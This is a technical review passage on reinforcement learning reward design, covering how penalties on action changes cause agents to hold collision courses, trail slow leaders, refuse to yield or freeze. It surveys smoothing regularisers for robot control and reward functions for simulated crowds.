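The regulations also conflict with a common own-motion penalty. They require a change of course to be large enough for the other ship to notice, and warn against a succession of small alterations. A squared action-change penalty is smaller for such a succession than for one decisive turn. An agent that began on a collision course might therefore stay on it too long because turning is penalized, even without a bearing penalty. A turn by the other ship would distinguish the two causes, because an agent penalized for bearing change would turn with it, while one penalized only for its own steering would have no such reason to turn.

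Missile engineers use steady bearing to produce collisions on purpose. Proportional navigation is a steering rule for an interceptor that depends on the line of sight, the straight line from the interceptor to its target:

turn rate = N × rate at which the line of sight turns

*Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* gives this rule with a short time delay, where N is a positive constant. Suppose an interceptor in the example above starts by flying due north at 13 m/s. Its line of sight to the target turns right at 0.05 radians per second, so with N = 3 the interceptor turns right at 0.15 radians per second. As the interceptor's sideways speed approaches the target's, the line of sight turns more slowly, and so does the interceptor. Once the line of sight stops turning, the interceptor flies straight to the meeting point.

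Proportional navigation does not require a forecast of the target's path. According to *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation*, it accounts for the attacks of two small fly species, one with N near 3 and a delay of 28 milliseconds, the other with N near 1.5 and a delay of 18 milliseconds. An interceptor also does not need to know its distance to the target. In *Reinforcement Learning for Angle-Only Intercept Guidance of Maneuvering Targets*, Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares (2019) trained a simulated missile that observed only the angles to its target and their rates of change. It was slightly more accurate than a conventional method with perfect information about the target's position, velocity and acceleration, but used slightly more fuel. The missile and target started nearly head-on at 3,000 and 4,000 m/s, so they were already closing fast and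 the policy only had to correct the missile's aim.

The result changes if the designer measures the other agent's direction relative to the agent's heading instead of north. Keeping the target dead ahead leads to pursuit, in which the agent heads for the target's current position and ends up behind it. At 13 m/s in the example above, a pursuer would need about 9.0 seconds to catch the target, compared with 8.3 seconds on the straight collision course. Animals use both methods. *Visual versus visual-inertial guidance in hawks pursuing terrestrial targets* lists falcons, bats and robber flies as users of proportional navigation, and blowflies, tiger beetles and honeybees as pursuers. An agent that kept a stationary object exactly to one side would circle it.

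The interceptor drone's reward includes a term of this kind, a bonus for keeping the target in the centre of the camera image. Van Hamersveld and colleagues note that this bonus encourages tail-chasing, and they gave it a low weight so that it would not override the rest of the pursuit. Other terms reward closing in. One rewards each reduction in distance but stops growing beyond a safe closing speed. Another is a bonus for interception that shrinks with time, so that the drone does not gain by loitering near its target to collect the smaller rewards.

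*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) separates the terms in a similar way. It trains a simulated ship to test another ship's safety by steering towards it. One reward term compares the ship's course with an interception heading, and another discourages changes of course. The interception term has more influence early in an episode, and the smoothness term gains influence later. In both projects, the designers wanted the agent to approach another agent and wrote a term for that. In an ordinary navigation task, a bearing penalty could act like the interception term without the designers noticing.

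### Staying behind

A penalty on an agent's own actions can also lead it to follow another agent, as in the earlier example of the car behind the lorry. Suppose the agent loses 0.04 in progress reward for each second it spends behind a slow leader, and passing takes two lane changes with a penalty of 1 each. Passing gives a higher return only if the agent would otherwise be stuck for more than 2/0.04 = 50 seconds.

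*Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) uses a reward with this structure for simulated cars that can change left, change right or keep their lane. Each car's reward is its own speed times one weight, minus a second weight whenever it changes lane. If the speed weight were 0.01 per second and the leader were 4 m/s too slow, the loss would be 0.04, as in the illustration. If the leader were only 1 m/s too slow, passing would be worthwhile only when the expected wait behind it was more than 200 seconds.

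Discounting raises the threshold, as it did in the freezing calculation. If we treat both lane changes as immediate, a discount factor of 0.99 per second raises it from 50 seconds to 69. At 0.98 or below, no wait is long enough to justify changing lanes.

The best policy also depends on the leader's plans, which the agent seldom knows. Suppose half of all slow leaders turn off after 10 seconds and the rest stay in front for 200. An agent that never passes loses 4.2 in reward on average, and one that passes at once loses 2. The best policy is to wait 10 seconds and pass only if the leader is still there, which loses 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 on average. By the earlier calculation, a lone agent with a fixed penalty and a constant gain should switch immediately or never. Here the agent gains information by waiting, so the penalty makes it hesitate behind every slow car.

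Switching costs also lengthen waiting in games with several players. In *Stochastic Switching Games* (2018), two players can each pay to change the conditions of a market they share. When the cost parameter rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the expected time the market spent in one condition grew from 1.9 to 6.5, and in another from 0.1 to 0.4. The players switched less often at the higher cost but spent more on switching in total and earned less.

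An own-action penalty is enough to cause this kind of following. The effect disappears when the leader drives as fast as the agent wants to go, or when the agent expects a long enough wait behind it. A penalty on squared sideways acceleration would also discourage passing much less on a clear road, because the agent can change lanes more gently. Doubling the duration of a lane change cuts the sideways acceleration to a quarter and the total squared penalty to an eighth.

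An agent stuck behind a leader may look just like one that is tracking the leader. But when the leader turns into a side road, the stuck agent speeds up, while the tracking agent loses reward if it does not follow.

### Refusing to yield

Suppose an agent's vehicle and another vehicle approach a crossing. The agent receives a penalty of 10 for a crash and 3 for braking, and braking always prevents a crash. If the other vehicle continues with probability p, the expected penalty for driving on is 10p, so the agent brakes only if p is above 0.3. Raising the braking penalty to 6 raises this threshold to 0.6. When p is 0.5, the agent therefore brakes if the braking penalty is 3 but drives on if it is 6.

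The threshold can rise without any change in the penalty weight. A squared penalty is larger when braking is late, so an agent that notices the other vehicle late may face a penalty of 6 instead of 3.

This effect occurs only if the penalty applies to the agent's own braking or change of speed. If there is no penalty for braking, the agent yields whenever there is any risk of a crash. It also yields if braking is penalized less than a crash and the other vehicle is certain to continue. If braking is penalized more than a crash, the agent never yields, even to a vehicle that cannot stop.

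So far p has been fixed, but another driver may be making the same calculation. Game theorists call this situation Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. If both agents have the costs above, there are two stable outcomes in which one always yields and the other never does. There is also an equilibrium in which both act at random, each continuing with probability 0.3 when braking costs 3 and 0.6 when it costs 6. At these probabilities, braking and continuing are equally good for the other agent. Both continue, and crash, with probability 0.09 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so doubling the cost of braking quadruples the risk of a crash.

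Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, describe how pedestrians learn that they can step in front of a vehicle that always yields, so that it makes little progress. Roboticists call this the Freezing Robot Problem. The vehicle stops because others exploit its caution, whereas the freezing derived earlier occurs when the penalty for moving exceeds the reward. Some penalty for yielding therefore helps the vehicle get through traffic, and a designer cannot simply set that penalty to zero.

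Their experiment used the Sequential Chicken model, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian repeatedly choose to go fast or slow as they approach a crossing point. The model measures how bad a crash is in seconds of delay. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) reports that earlier laboratory studies fitted the model with one number, the value of avoiding a collision relative to the value of saving time. The threshold in the illustration also depends only on a ratio, the braking penalty divided by the crash penalty, so doubling the braking penalty changes the agent's decision exactly as halving the crash penalty would.

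Soni and Fox had 27 people make 20 crossings each in front of a real vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 m/s. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best when it treated a crash as being as bad as a 3-second delay, whereas the vehicle's controller assumed 100 seconds. The researchers suggest that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as collisions. A passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment, and people in three trials said they had deliberately tested this. The experiment supports the model's account of yielding under slow, protected conditions, but it did not vary a penalty on braking.

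An agent may also learn to influence the other's choice. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), simulated pedestrians gave way more than 60% of the time when a vehicle was within 5 m and had approached at over 2.5 m/s. They were also more likely to give way to a vehicle that was accelerating at close range. A fast approach therefore lowers the chance that such a pedestrian continues to below 0.4. An agent that loses 6 in reward by braking would then drive on, because its own speed has made the pedestrian likely enough to give way that driving on is the best choice.

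## Experiments in robot and continuous control

Robotics researchers have measured how smoothing affects trained policies in simulators and on a few real machines, nearly always with a single agent. Most of these experiments build the smoothing into the training loss, and few vary a reward penalty on change.

### The 2024 smoothness benchmark

Christmann and colleagues give the earlier warning about overly large penalty weights in the introduction to their benchmark, as a reason not to change the reward. They do not test the warning, since none of their seven methods changes the reward.

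Their benchmark has eight tasks. Four are standard test problems: balancing a pendulum, reaching with a small arm, landing a spacecraft and running with a four-legged "ant". In the fifth, a robot hand turns a cube to a target orientation. The other three use a four-legged robot, which has to copy a recorded gait, follow a commanded velocity or stand on its hind legs. Christmann and colleagues trained every method with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated each run with nine random seeds. They measured smoothness with a score that Mysore and colleagues had introduced:

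Sm = (2/(n fₛ)) Σ Mᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ and Mᵢ are the frequency and amplitude of the i-th of n frequency bands in the agent's commands, and fₛ is the sampling frequency. Fast oscillation raises the score, so a lower score means smoother commands. A constant command scores zero, so a policy that does nothing looks perfectly smooth. The score is therefore of little use without the return. On the cube task, for example, one method cut the score from 1.82 to 0.09, but the return fell from 5,025 to 166.

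The best method overall combined LipsNet and L2C2. Its commands were 26.8% smoother on average than those of plain PPO, and its return fell by at most 2.8%. These figures exclude the ant and the lander, where results varied widely between methods. On the ant, the combination raised the return from 833 to 1,684. On the lander, it lowered the smoothness score by 85% (lower is smoother), but the return dropped from 170 to −281. The return of a similar combination, LipsNet with CAPS, fell to −304. Christmann and colleagues suspect that these policies got stuck early in training, optimising smoothness before they had learned to land. If so, this was a failure of learning that a better schedule might have prevented.

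On a real four-legged robot, every method earned a similar return over six-second runs. The differences in smoothness also shrank, because training with randomised physics and sensor noise had already made the ordinary policies smoother. The policies differed more clearly when the robot left the ground or ended up on its back. The ordinary policies tended to send sudden bursts of oscillating commands, which could have damaged the motors. The LipsNet and L2C2 policy stopped moving until the robot was upright again, as a designer would want in that situation.

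### Smoothing through the loss

The training loss, to which a smoothing regulariser adds its term, is the quantity that the algorithm minimises when it adjusts the policy's network:

total loss = L_RL + λL_smooth

L_RL is the algorithm's usual loss, which depends on the task reward. L_smooth measures how sharply the policy's output changes between successive or similar states.

When the penalty is part of the reward, the agent must happen to try smoother actions before it can learn that they earn more. Xie and colleagues add that designers tend to keep such penalties small to protect the task reward, and that on hard tasks a small penalty may have no effect. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that reward penalties can increase oscillation when the agent rarely receives any task reward.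 A smoothness term in the loss depends less on chance, because the algorithm can calculate directly how to adjust the network to make its output smoother.

The two approaches should also differ in their side effects. A penalty in the reward counts towards the return, so the agent gains by reaching situations that will require little change later. This is why following the slow lorry could be the best policy in the earlier example. A regulariser usually compares the policy's outputs at states from past experience and does not change the return, so it does not create this incentive. But it still favours similar outputs, and L_smooth is zero for a policy that chooses the same action everywhere. Too large a weight can therefore also produce an agent that does very little.

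### How the regularisers work

Mysore and colleagues' method, CAPS, has two terms. The temporal term takes two successive states from the agent's experience and penalises the distance between the actions that the policy π chooses in them:

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

The spatial term adds random noise to sₜ to produce a nearby state s̄, and penalises the difference there:

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖

Each term has its own weight. The temporal term smooths the commands along the path the agent follows, and the spatial term prevents a small sensor error from causing a large change in command. But the random noise can produce states the robot would never visit. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) instead draws the nearby state from a region whose size depends on how far the state moved in one step. It also smooths the value network, which estimates future reward.

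Lee and colleagues' gradient-based variant, Grad-CAPS, penalises a change in the rate of change. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, give its temporal term as

L_T = ‖(aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁)/(tanh(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁) + ε)‖²

The numerator is zero when the action rises or falls by the same amount at every step, so the agent can make a large change at a constant rate without penalty. In the denominator, tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, a jump of 0.1 after two equal actions adds about 1.0 to the loss, and a jump of 2 adds about 4.3. Without the denominator, the values would be 0.01 and 4. Grad-CAPS therefore penalizes small jitter that ordinary squared penalties barely penalize.

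Other methods limit the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow on its way to the output. If the constant is 2, a sensor error of 0.1 can't change the command by more than 0.2. One technique, spectral normalisation, enforces such a limit by rescaling the network's weights. Christmann and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, and this was the method that nearly wiped out the return on the cube task. A single limit for all states is a blunt tool, since an emergency stop may require a large change of command after a small change in the sensor readings. LipsNet learns a limit K(s) that depends on the state. It divides the network's raw output f(s) by the size of its gradient and multiplies the result by the limit:

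action = K(s) f(s)/(‖∇f(s)‖ + ε)

Xie and colleagues limit how strongly the action responds to the character's state by adding 10‖J‖² to the loss. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of every number in the action with respect to every number in the state. They used the same weight of 10 for walking, running, backflips, table-tennis footwork and parkour, whereas a reward penalty often needs tuning for each task. In these tasks, a simulated character copies a reference motion, which is a separate input to the policy. J leaves that input out, so the action can still change quickly when the reference motion does, as in a backflip. An action-change penalty would penalize those changes too.

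Calculating the Jacobian J made each round of training about 1.5 times slower with an ordinary network. Xie and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by using a network that takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the character's state gives the part of the action that depends on the state, so the matrix is the Jacobian. The resulting policies also made a real four-legged robot hop while it swung an arm.

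### ASAP and the loss on Hopper

Kwak and Hwang's method, ASAP, replaces CAPS's artificial neighbours with states that could have occurred. It treats two states as similar if the same previous state could have led to either. An extra output of the network predicts the policy's next action from the previous state, which amounts to averaging the action over the states that might have followed. The spatial term then pulls the actual action towards this prediction. The temporal term comes from Grad-CAPS.

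Across six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3% compared with plain PPO. The score fell by 89.5% on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and by 80.4% on Walker, a two-legged one, but by only 17% to 29% on the other four. Walker's return rose from 2,654 to 3,128, while Hopper's fell by about 7%, from 2,902 to 2,691.

Kwak and Hwang suggest that ASAP smoothed too much when Hopper had to change its action quickly. Hopper's return was 2,963 with the temporal term alone, so the drop coincided with adding the spatial term. But the drop may be due to chance, because returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 700 to 1,000. There was no such drop when Kwak and Hwang trained Hopper with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm. When Ahn and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, ASAP's return was slightly higher than the unsmoothed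 policy's (2,780 compared with 2,658).

Kwak and Hwang also tested ASAP on more realistic simulated robots. With ASAP, an arm reaching for a target had an average error of 0.62 cm instead of 0.90 cm. When the arm had to lift a cube, the average return hardly changed, but its standard deviation roughly doubled. They attribute the larger deviation to some runs in which smoothing restricted exploration and the agent failed to learn the task properly.

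### The repaired L2C2

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, set out to explain why L2C2 often smoothed so little. They found three faults:

- L2C2 should give more weight to comparison states close to the current one. But when a state contains many numbers, almost every randomly chosen point lies near the edge of the region, so nearly all comparisons received the lowest weight.
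- Its measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities levels off, so the largest differences produced hardly any correction.
- It averaged over all the data, giving no priority to the states where the policy was most abrupt.

Their version rescales the distances, uses a measure that keeps growing and gives more weight to the worst cases. In tests on three tasks with two algorithms, it made the actions smoother every time and raised the return in every case except Hopper with one of the algorithms. Stronger smoothing lowered the return on the ant, whose task is to run as fast as possible. The ant could still walk at every setting, so this looks like an ordinary trade-off between smoothness and speed rather than freezing.

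### CATS and what it proves

Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial term. Their method, CATS, uses only a squared version of CAPS's temporal term and raises its weight steadily during training. After k of K training steps, the loss is

L_RL + (k/K)λL_T

Ahn and colleagues prove that a temporal term also affects pairs of states that do not follow one another. If two states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′, the term pulls the actions in u and v towards the action in s′, and therefore towards each other. Researchers had generally assumed that a temporal term could not reduce sensitivity to sensor noise, because it compares only consecutive states.

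The proof makes this exact. Fix s′ and draw u and v independently from the states that lead to it. Let V be the variance of the actions in those states, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The expected squared distance between the actions in u and v is 2V. The expected squared distance between the action in u and the action in s′ is V plus the squared distance from the mean action to the action in s′, so it is at least V. Averaging over all next states gives

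E‖π(u) − π(v)‖² ≤ 2E‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

The right-hand side is twice the temporal penalty. The theorem guarantees similar actions in nearby states only if those states often lead to the same next states, which is plausible for many physical systems but depends on the task. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, CATS was about as insensitive to sensor noise as several methods with a spatial term, except on the lander trained with SAC.

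CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average. The table gives some of Ahn and colleagues' results for two tasks. LipsNet++ is a later version of LipsNet that filters its inputs and penalises the Jacobian.

| Method | Hopper with PPO: return | Hopper: smoothness score | Ant with SAC: return | Ant: smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,658 | 1.162 | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 0.471 | 3,482 | 2.264 |
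| L2C2 (original) | 2,704 | 1.502 | 2,927 | 2.276 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,309 | 0.578 | 3,609 | 1.940 |
| ASAP | 2,780 | 0.441 | 3,588 | 1.383 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 0.543 | 4,283 | 2.264 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.222 | 4,251 | 0.557 |

The 95% confidence intervals for these returns range from ±220 to ±918 points, so many of the differences in return could be due to chance. CATS's advantage in smoothness is much clearer. The comparison somewhat favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned its weight to make the policy as smooth as possible while keeping the return close to that of the unsmoothed policy. They tuned LipsNet++ in the same way but took the settings for the other methods from Kwak and Hwang's work.

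Ahn and colleagues also tested whether the gradual increase in weight matters. When they applied the full weight to the ant from the start of SAC training, its return was 2,572, compared with 4,251 for the gradual increase and 3,656 without smoothing. This resembles Freitag and colleagues' finding that robots did better when they learned the task before the other reward terms were added. But the ant trained at full weight was also smoother, with a score of 0.290 instead of 0.557, and this may explain some of the lost return. On Hopper with PPO, the two schedules produced almost the same smoothness. The gradual increase again gave the higher return, 3,002 compared with 2,664, but the difference is well within the uncertainty.

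Smoothing helped on a real robot arm. In simulation, plain PPO, CAPS and CATS all learned to hold the arm within 10 cm of a target for a second in every trial. On the real arm, plain PPO did so for 8.3% of 36 targets, CAPS for 50.0% and CATS for 72.2%. With plain PPO, the arm oscillated too much to stay near the target. Ahn and colleagues left penalties out of the reward, so the experiment does not show how well a change penalty would have worked.

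### An action-change penalty in object localisation

Singh and Singh (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization*, did vary the weight of a penalty in the reward. Their agent corrects the box that a separate detection program has drawn around an object in a photograph. At each step it moves or resizes the box and can choose to stop. Its reward is

5ΔIoU − 0.05 − λ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖

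IoU measures how well the agent's box matches the correct one. It is the area the boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. ΔIoU is the improvement in IoU in one step. The agent also receives a bonus of 5 × IoU if it stops or reaches a good enough match before it runs out of steps.

The table shows the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 and the mean average precision (mAP), a broader measure of detection quality. VOC contains everyday photographs, and VisDrone contains aerial images.

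| Penalty weight λ | VOC: share of good boxes | VOC: mAP | VisDrone: share of good boxes | VisDrone: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.504 | 0.490 | 0.669 | 0.189 |
| 0 | 0.501 | 0.452 | 0.694 | 0.177 |
| 0.05 | 0.506 | 0.428 | 0.666 | 0.167 |
| 0.10 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.661 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.511 | 0.434 | 0.667 | 0.174 |
| 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.663 | 0.168 |
| 0.70 | 0.503 | 0.422 | 0.676 | 0.175 |

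On VOC, a light penalty increased the share of good boxes and a heavy one removed the gain. Singh and Singh think that light smoothing stops the agent from overshooting when a box is already well placed, while a weight of 0.50 makes it commit too early. This pattern didn't hold on VisDrone, where 0.10 was the worst weight and no penalty gave the largest share of good boxes. On both datasets, every penalty weight gave a lower mAP than no penalty. Most of the differences are small and have no error bars, so some may be due to chance.

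The trained agent took only 1.0 to 1.2 steps per box on average. The penalty on change does not apply to the first step, because there is no previous action, so an agent can avoid it completely by stopping after one adjustment. Stopping then would be a side effect if the box needed more adjustments. However, the fixed deduction of 0.05 per step and the bonus for finishing also encourage stopping early, and the experiment does not separate their effects from the penalty's.

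Another version of the reward failed. It penalised the box for departing from the position it would have reached at constant velocity, which is a motion-change penalty on acceleration, and it also rewarded IoU itself. By the 26th round of training, the agent hardly used its stop signal any more. It jittered until it ran out of steps, and mAP fell to 0.035. Singh and Singh blame the combination of the two terms and report that an action-change penalty solved the problem. Their final reward also rewards improvement in IoU, so the new penalty may not fully explain the fix. Even without a change penalty, an agent that earns reward for overlap at every step can lose reward by stopping.

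### Legged robots

Designers of walking robots routinely penalize changes in action, but published cases showing that the penalty made a robot stand still or shuffle are hard to find. One reason may be that designers reduce the penalty's weight when a robot doesn't walk and publish only the version that works.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a similar symptom in a robot that has to cross difficult terrain. When the only reward drawing it forward was for following the commanded velocity, the robot remained too timid to cross. Designers often solve this with a reward for reaching a position, but this robot could not track its position. Instead, it received a bonus whenever its forward speed fell within a band around the command, so it could earn some reward for moving without matching the command closely. The reward also included a penalty on action changes, but that does not establish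 that the penalty caused the timidity.

The same robot loses reward for foot acceleration only above 30 m/s². A threshold like this discourages hard landings without penalizing gentler movements.

Published weights give only a rough idea of how strongly a penalty discourages movement. *MPC-Injection* (2026) uses a weight of 0.045 on the squared action change of a four-legged robot, compared with 0.1 in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. If twelve joint commands each changed by 0.5 in one step, the penalties would be 0.135 and 0.3. As in the freezing calculation, neither penalty alone is enough to tell whether standing still would yield more reward than moving. The action units also matter because doubling the numbers that represent the same movement quadruples a squared penalty.

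Some designers set a lower limit on the total reward for each step instead of changing individual penalty weights. In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025), the reward for a step becomes zero if the penalties exceed the positive terms, which keeps large penalties from destabilising training. Its penalties are for torque, collisions, stepping near edges and inaccurate foot movement, but the same limit would work with a change penalty. It would remove the agent's incentive to end an episode early to escape negative rewards. However, once the reward for a step has reached zero, further jerking does not reduce it.

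### Emergencies and other agents

Most of these simulated tasks contain no other agents, so they can't reveal tracking, approach or a refusal to yield. They also contain few emergencies, and an average return would hide a rare failure. Suppose a walking robot has to dodge a falling object in one episode out of 1,000, and smoothing makes it fail every time. Even if it earned nothing in those episodes, its average return would drop by only 0.1%, while each return in the comparison of CATS with other methods is uncertain by more than 5%.

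Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested conditions closer to an emergency with a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. It received a series of velocity commands, each lasting 1.5 seconds and followed by a half-second pause. Partway through training, the policy smoothed by their regulariser followed the commands less accurately than the ordinary policy. By the end of training, there was no significant difference in accuracy, and the smoothed policy used less energy. When they then removed the pauses and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over with the ordinary policy but kept its balance with the smoothed one.

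In this demonstration, smoother control made a sudden change easier to handle, although the theory for a single agent predicts that penalising change delays the response. Both can be true because a robot that is already oscillating is closer to falling. The test differed from a real emergency because the robot had practised with random velocity commands and had nothing to avoid. Both policies also had the same smoothness terms in their rewards, so the test measured only the effect of the added regulariser.

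## Experiments with simulated crowds and games

Films and games use simulated crowds, and some researchers train the pedestrians in them by reinforcement learning. With dozens of agents in each other's way, each one has to learn when to stop, go round or press on. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) compares ten main reward functions. One comparison tests the effect of adding a penalty on acceleration.

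They used five scenarios:

- In Circle, 40 agents start on the edge of a circle and walk to the opposite side, past obstacles in the middle.
- In Corridor, 50 agents start at the two ends and have to swap ends.
- In Crossing, two streams with 50 agents in total meet at right angles.
- In Choke, 20 agents squeeze through a narrow opening in a wall.
- In Car, a large moving obstacle blocks the way of 20 agents until it has passed.

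Each agent has 20 seconds, divided into 200 steps, and leaves the simulation when it touches its goal. All ten rewards include a one-time bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, eight times for each reward in each scenario.

### The energy model

The study assumes that people tend to walk in the way that uses the least energy. A standard formula from biomechanics gives the energy per kilogram of body mass that a walker uses in a time step Δt:

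E = (b + cv²)Δt

Here v is speed, b is the energy the body uses each second even at rest, and c sets the extra cost of walking. Typical values are b = 2.23 and c = 1.26. Walking one metre takes 1/v seconds and therefore costs b/v + cv. A slow walker spends too long on the way, and a fast one works too hard. The cost per metre is lowest at

vₚ = √(b/c) ≈ 1.33 m/s

where it is 2√(bc), or about 3.35 joules per kilogram.

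This formula penalises speed, not change. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore derived a second version that includes acceleration:

E = (b + |v·a + c v₀·v|)Δt

Now v₀ and v are the velocities before and after the step, a is the acceleration, and the dots denote dot products. The two formulas agree at a steady velocity. Speeding up takes extra energy because the walker has to supply kinetic energy. Slowing down saves energy as long as the walker just stops pushing and lets resistance slow them, but braking harder takes effort.

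The added term penalizes changes in motion and, like a squared penalty, favours gradual turns. At 1.33 m/s, a right-angle turn within one step of 0.1 seconds adds about 1.5 joules per kilogram, roughly the energy used to walk half a metre, while the same turn spread over nine steps adds about 0.2. But a dead stop in one step adds nothing, because the formula multiplies the walker's force by the new velocity, which is zero. Agents trained on this formula therefore have less reason to avoid emergency stops than agents trained with an ordinary penalty on squared acceleration.

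### Why standing still can be the best policy

The obvious reward is the negative of the energy used. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give two reasons why this reward fails, which correspond to a failure of learning and a fault in the reward.

Learning fails because of what happens in early attempts. An untrained agent moves at random and seldom reaches its goal. It is penalized for its resting energy use, b, until time runs out whether or not it moves, and moving adds to the penalty. The agent has not yet learned to shorten the episode by reaching the goal, but it can easily reduce its energy use by slowing down. It slows to a standstill and then no longer gathers the experience it needs to learn the way to the goal.

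The fault in the reward comes from discounting. Walking uses energy now, and its benefit is that the agent stops incurring b after it arrives, which counts for less the further away the goal is. For a lone walker with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.99 and no time limit, standing still forever has a discounted penalty of 22.3. If the goal is 8 m away, walking at 1.33 m/s has a penalty of 20.2, and the best constant speed is only about 0.9 m/s, with a penalty of 19.2. If the goal is 15 m away, walking at 1.33 m/s has a penalty of 30.2, and every other walking speed is also worse than standing still, so a perfect learner would never set off. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) includes an earlier calculation for a goal 8 m away with a time limit, in which standing still was also optimal at γ = 0.99.

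The time limit can have the same effect even without discounting. An agent that stands still for 20 seconds uses 44.6 joules per kilogram, which is less than it would use to walk to a goal more than 13.3 m away. A longer episode would solve this but slow down training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead tried a final penalty for agents that had not arrived, equal to an estimate of the energy they would still need to reach the goal. One version of the estimate assumes that the agent covers the remaining distance at its ideal speed. The other uses the agent's average speed towards the goal so far, with a minimum of 0.1 m/s, because the estimate would otherwise be very large for an agent that had hardly moved.

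### The guiding potential

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also added a reward for getting closer to the goal, which they call a guiding potential. With the simpler energy formula, the reward per second is then

−b − cv² + 2√(bc) × (speed towards the goal)

For an agent that walks straight to its goal, this equals −c(v − vₚ)². The reward is zero at 1.33 m/s and negative at any other speed. A discounted sum of zeros is still zero, so 1.33 m/s remains the best speed whatever the discount factor. Standing still now gives a reward of −2.23 per second.

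The name recalls potential-based shaping, but true shaping would not have helped because it preserves the discounted optimum, which was to stand still. It would have given the agent a small reward at every step, proportional to the remaining distance, and this would have made up for the missing progress. Kwiatkowski and colleagues left out this reward because they wanted agents to minimise total energy rather than discounted energy.

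### What the agents did

The table gives the average score, Energy+, for eight of the ten rewards. Energy+ is the energy used according to the acceleration formula plus the final penalty based on the agent's own average speed, and lower is better. In the "curriculum" rows, agents first trained for 200 rounds with the guiding potential and a penalty for walking too fast, then switched to an energy reward that kept the potential.

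| Reward in training | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Car | Choke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum, acceleration formula | 58.2 | 66.4 | 77.6 | 111.0 | 95.0 |
| Curriculum, speed formula | 61.6 | 72.6 | 85.3 | 112.8 | 112.2 |
| Curriculum, acceleration formula, no final penalty | 59.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 114.8 |
| Acceleration formula and potential from the start | 74.6 | 73.6 | 96.2 | 85.1 | 105.6 |
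| Speed formula and potential from the start | 67.1 | 81.3 | 102.8 | 108.3 | 106.4 |
| Speed formula, no potential | 459.5 | 454.0 | 450.7 | 463.3 | 460.3 |
| Speed matching | 60.1 | 81.0 | 68.4 | 126.3 | 276.6 |
| Penalty for walking too fast | 58.6 | 88.5 | 98.7 | 119.7 | 130.0 |

Without the guiding potential, agents stood still in every scenario. Most of the 459.5 in Circle must come from the final penalty, because standing still for the whole episode uses only about 44.6. Successful walkers in Circle used about 50 by the speed formula, so the motionless crowd would have been rated more efficient on energy alone. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2022. When they raised the collision penalty to 20 for 50 agents at a crossing, energy use was the lowest of any setting they tried, because most of the agents never moved. In other runs, one group walked to its goals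 while the other stood still.

None of these frozen crowds was trained with a change penalty. The 459.5 figure comes from a reward that penalises speed. However, in further experiments on Circle, agents trained on the acceleration formula also froze. They had already completed the curriculum's first phase, so they could reach their goals. When they then trained on the acceleration formula without the guiding potential or the final penalty, they soon stood still for the whole episode, even when the reward still included the bonus for arriving. The acceleration formula also penalises steady walking, so this result does not show that the penalty on changing speed caused the freezing.

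The learning trap probably doesn't explain this second freeze, because the agents had already learned to arrive; discounting is the more likely cause. Agents with no bonus for arriving froze at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they kept walking as efficiently as agents trained on the full curriculum. The time limit leaves some doubt about why they kept walking. If standing still used 44.6 and walking about 50, standing still may have been the better policy even without discounting, and the undiscounted agents may have kept walking only because further training never undid what they had learned first.

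### The effect of the acceleration term

With the guiding potential in place, the acceleration term made the agents move more smoothly without making their walks slower or longer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the curriculum with and without the term in Circle. Adding it reduced average acceleration from 0.679 to 0.339 m/s². Energy use calculated with the speed formula, which ignores acceleration, was 49.8 with the term and 50.5 without it, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

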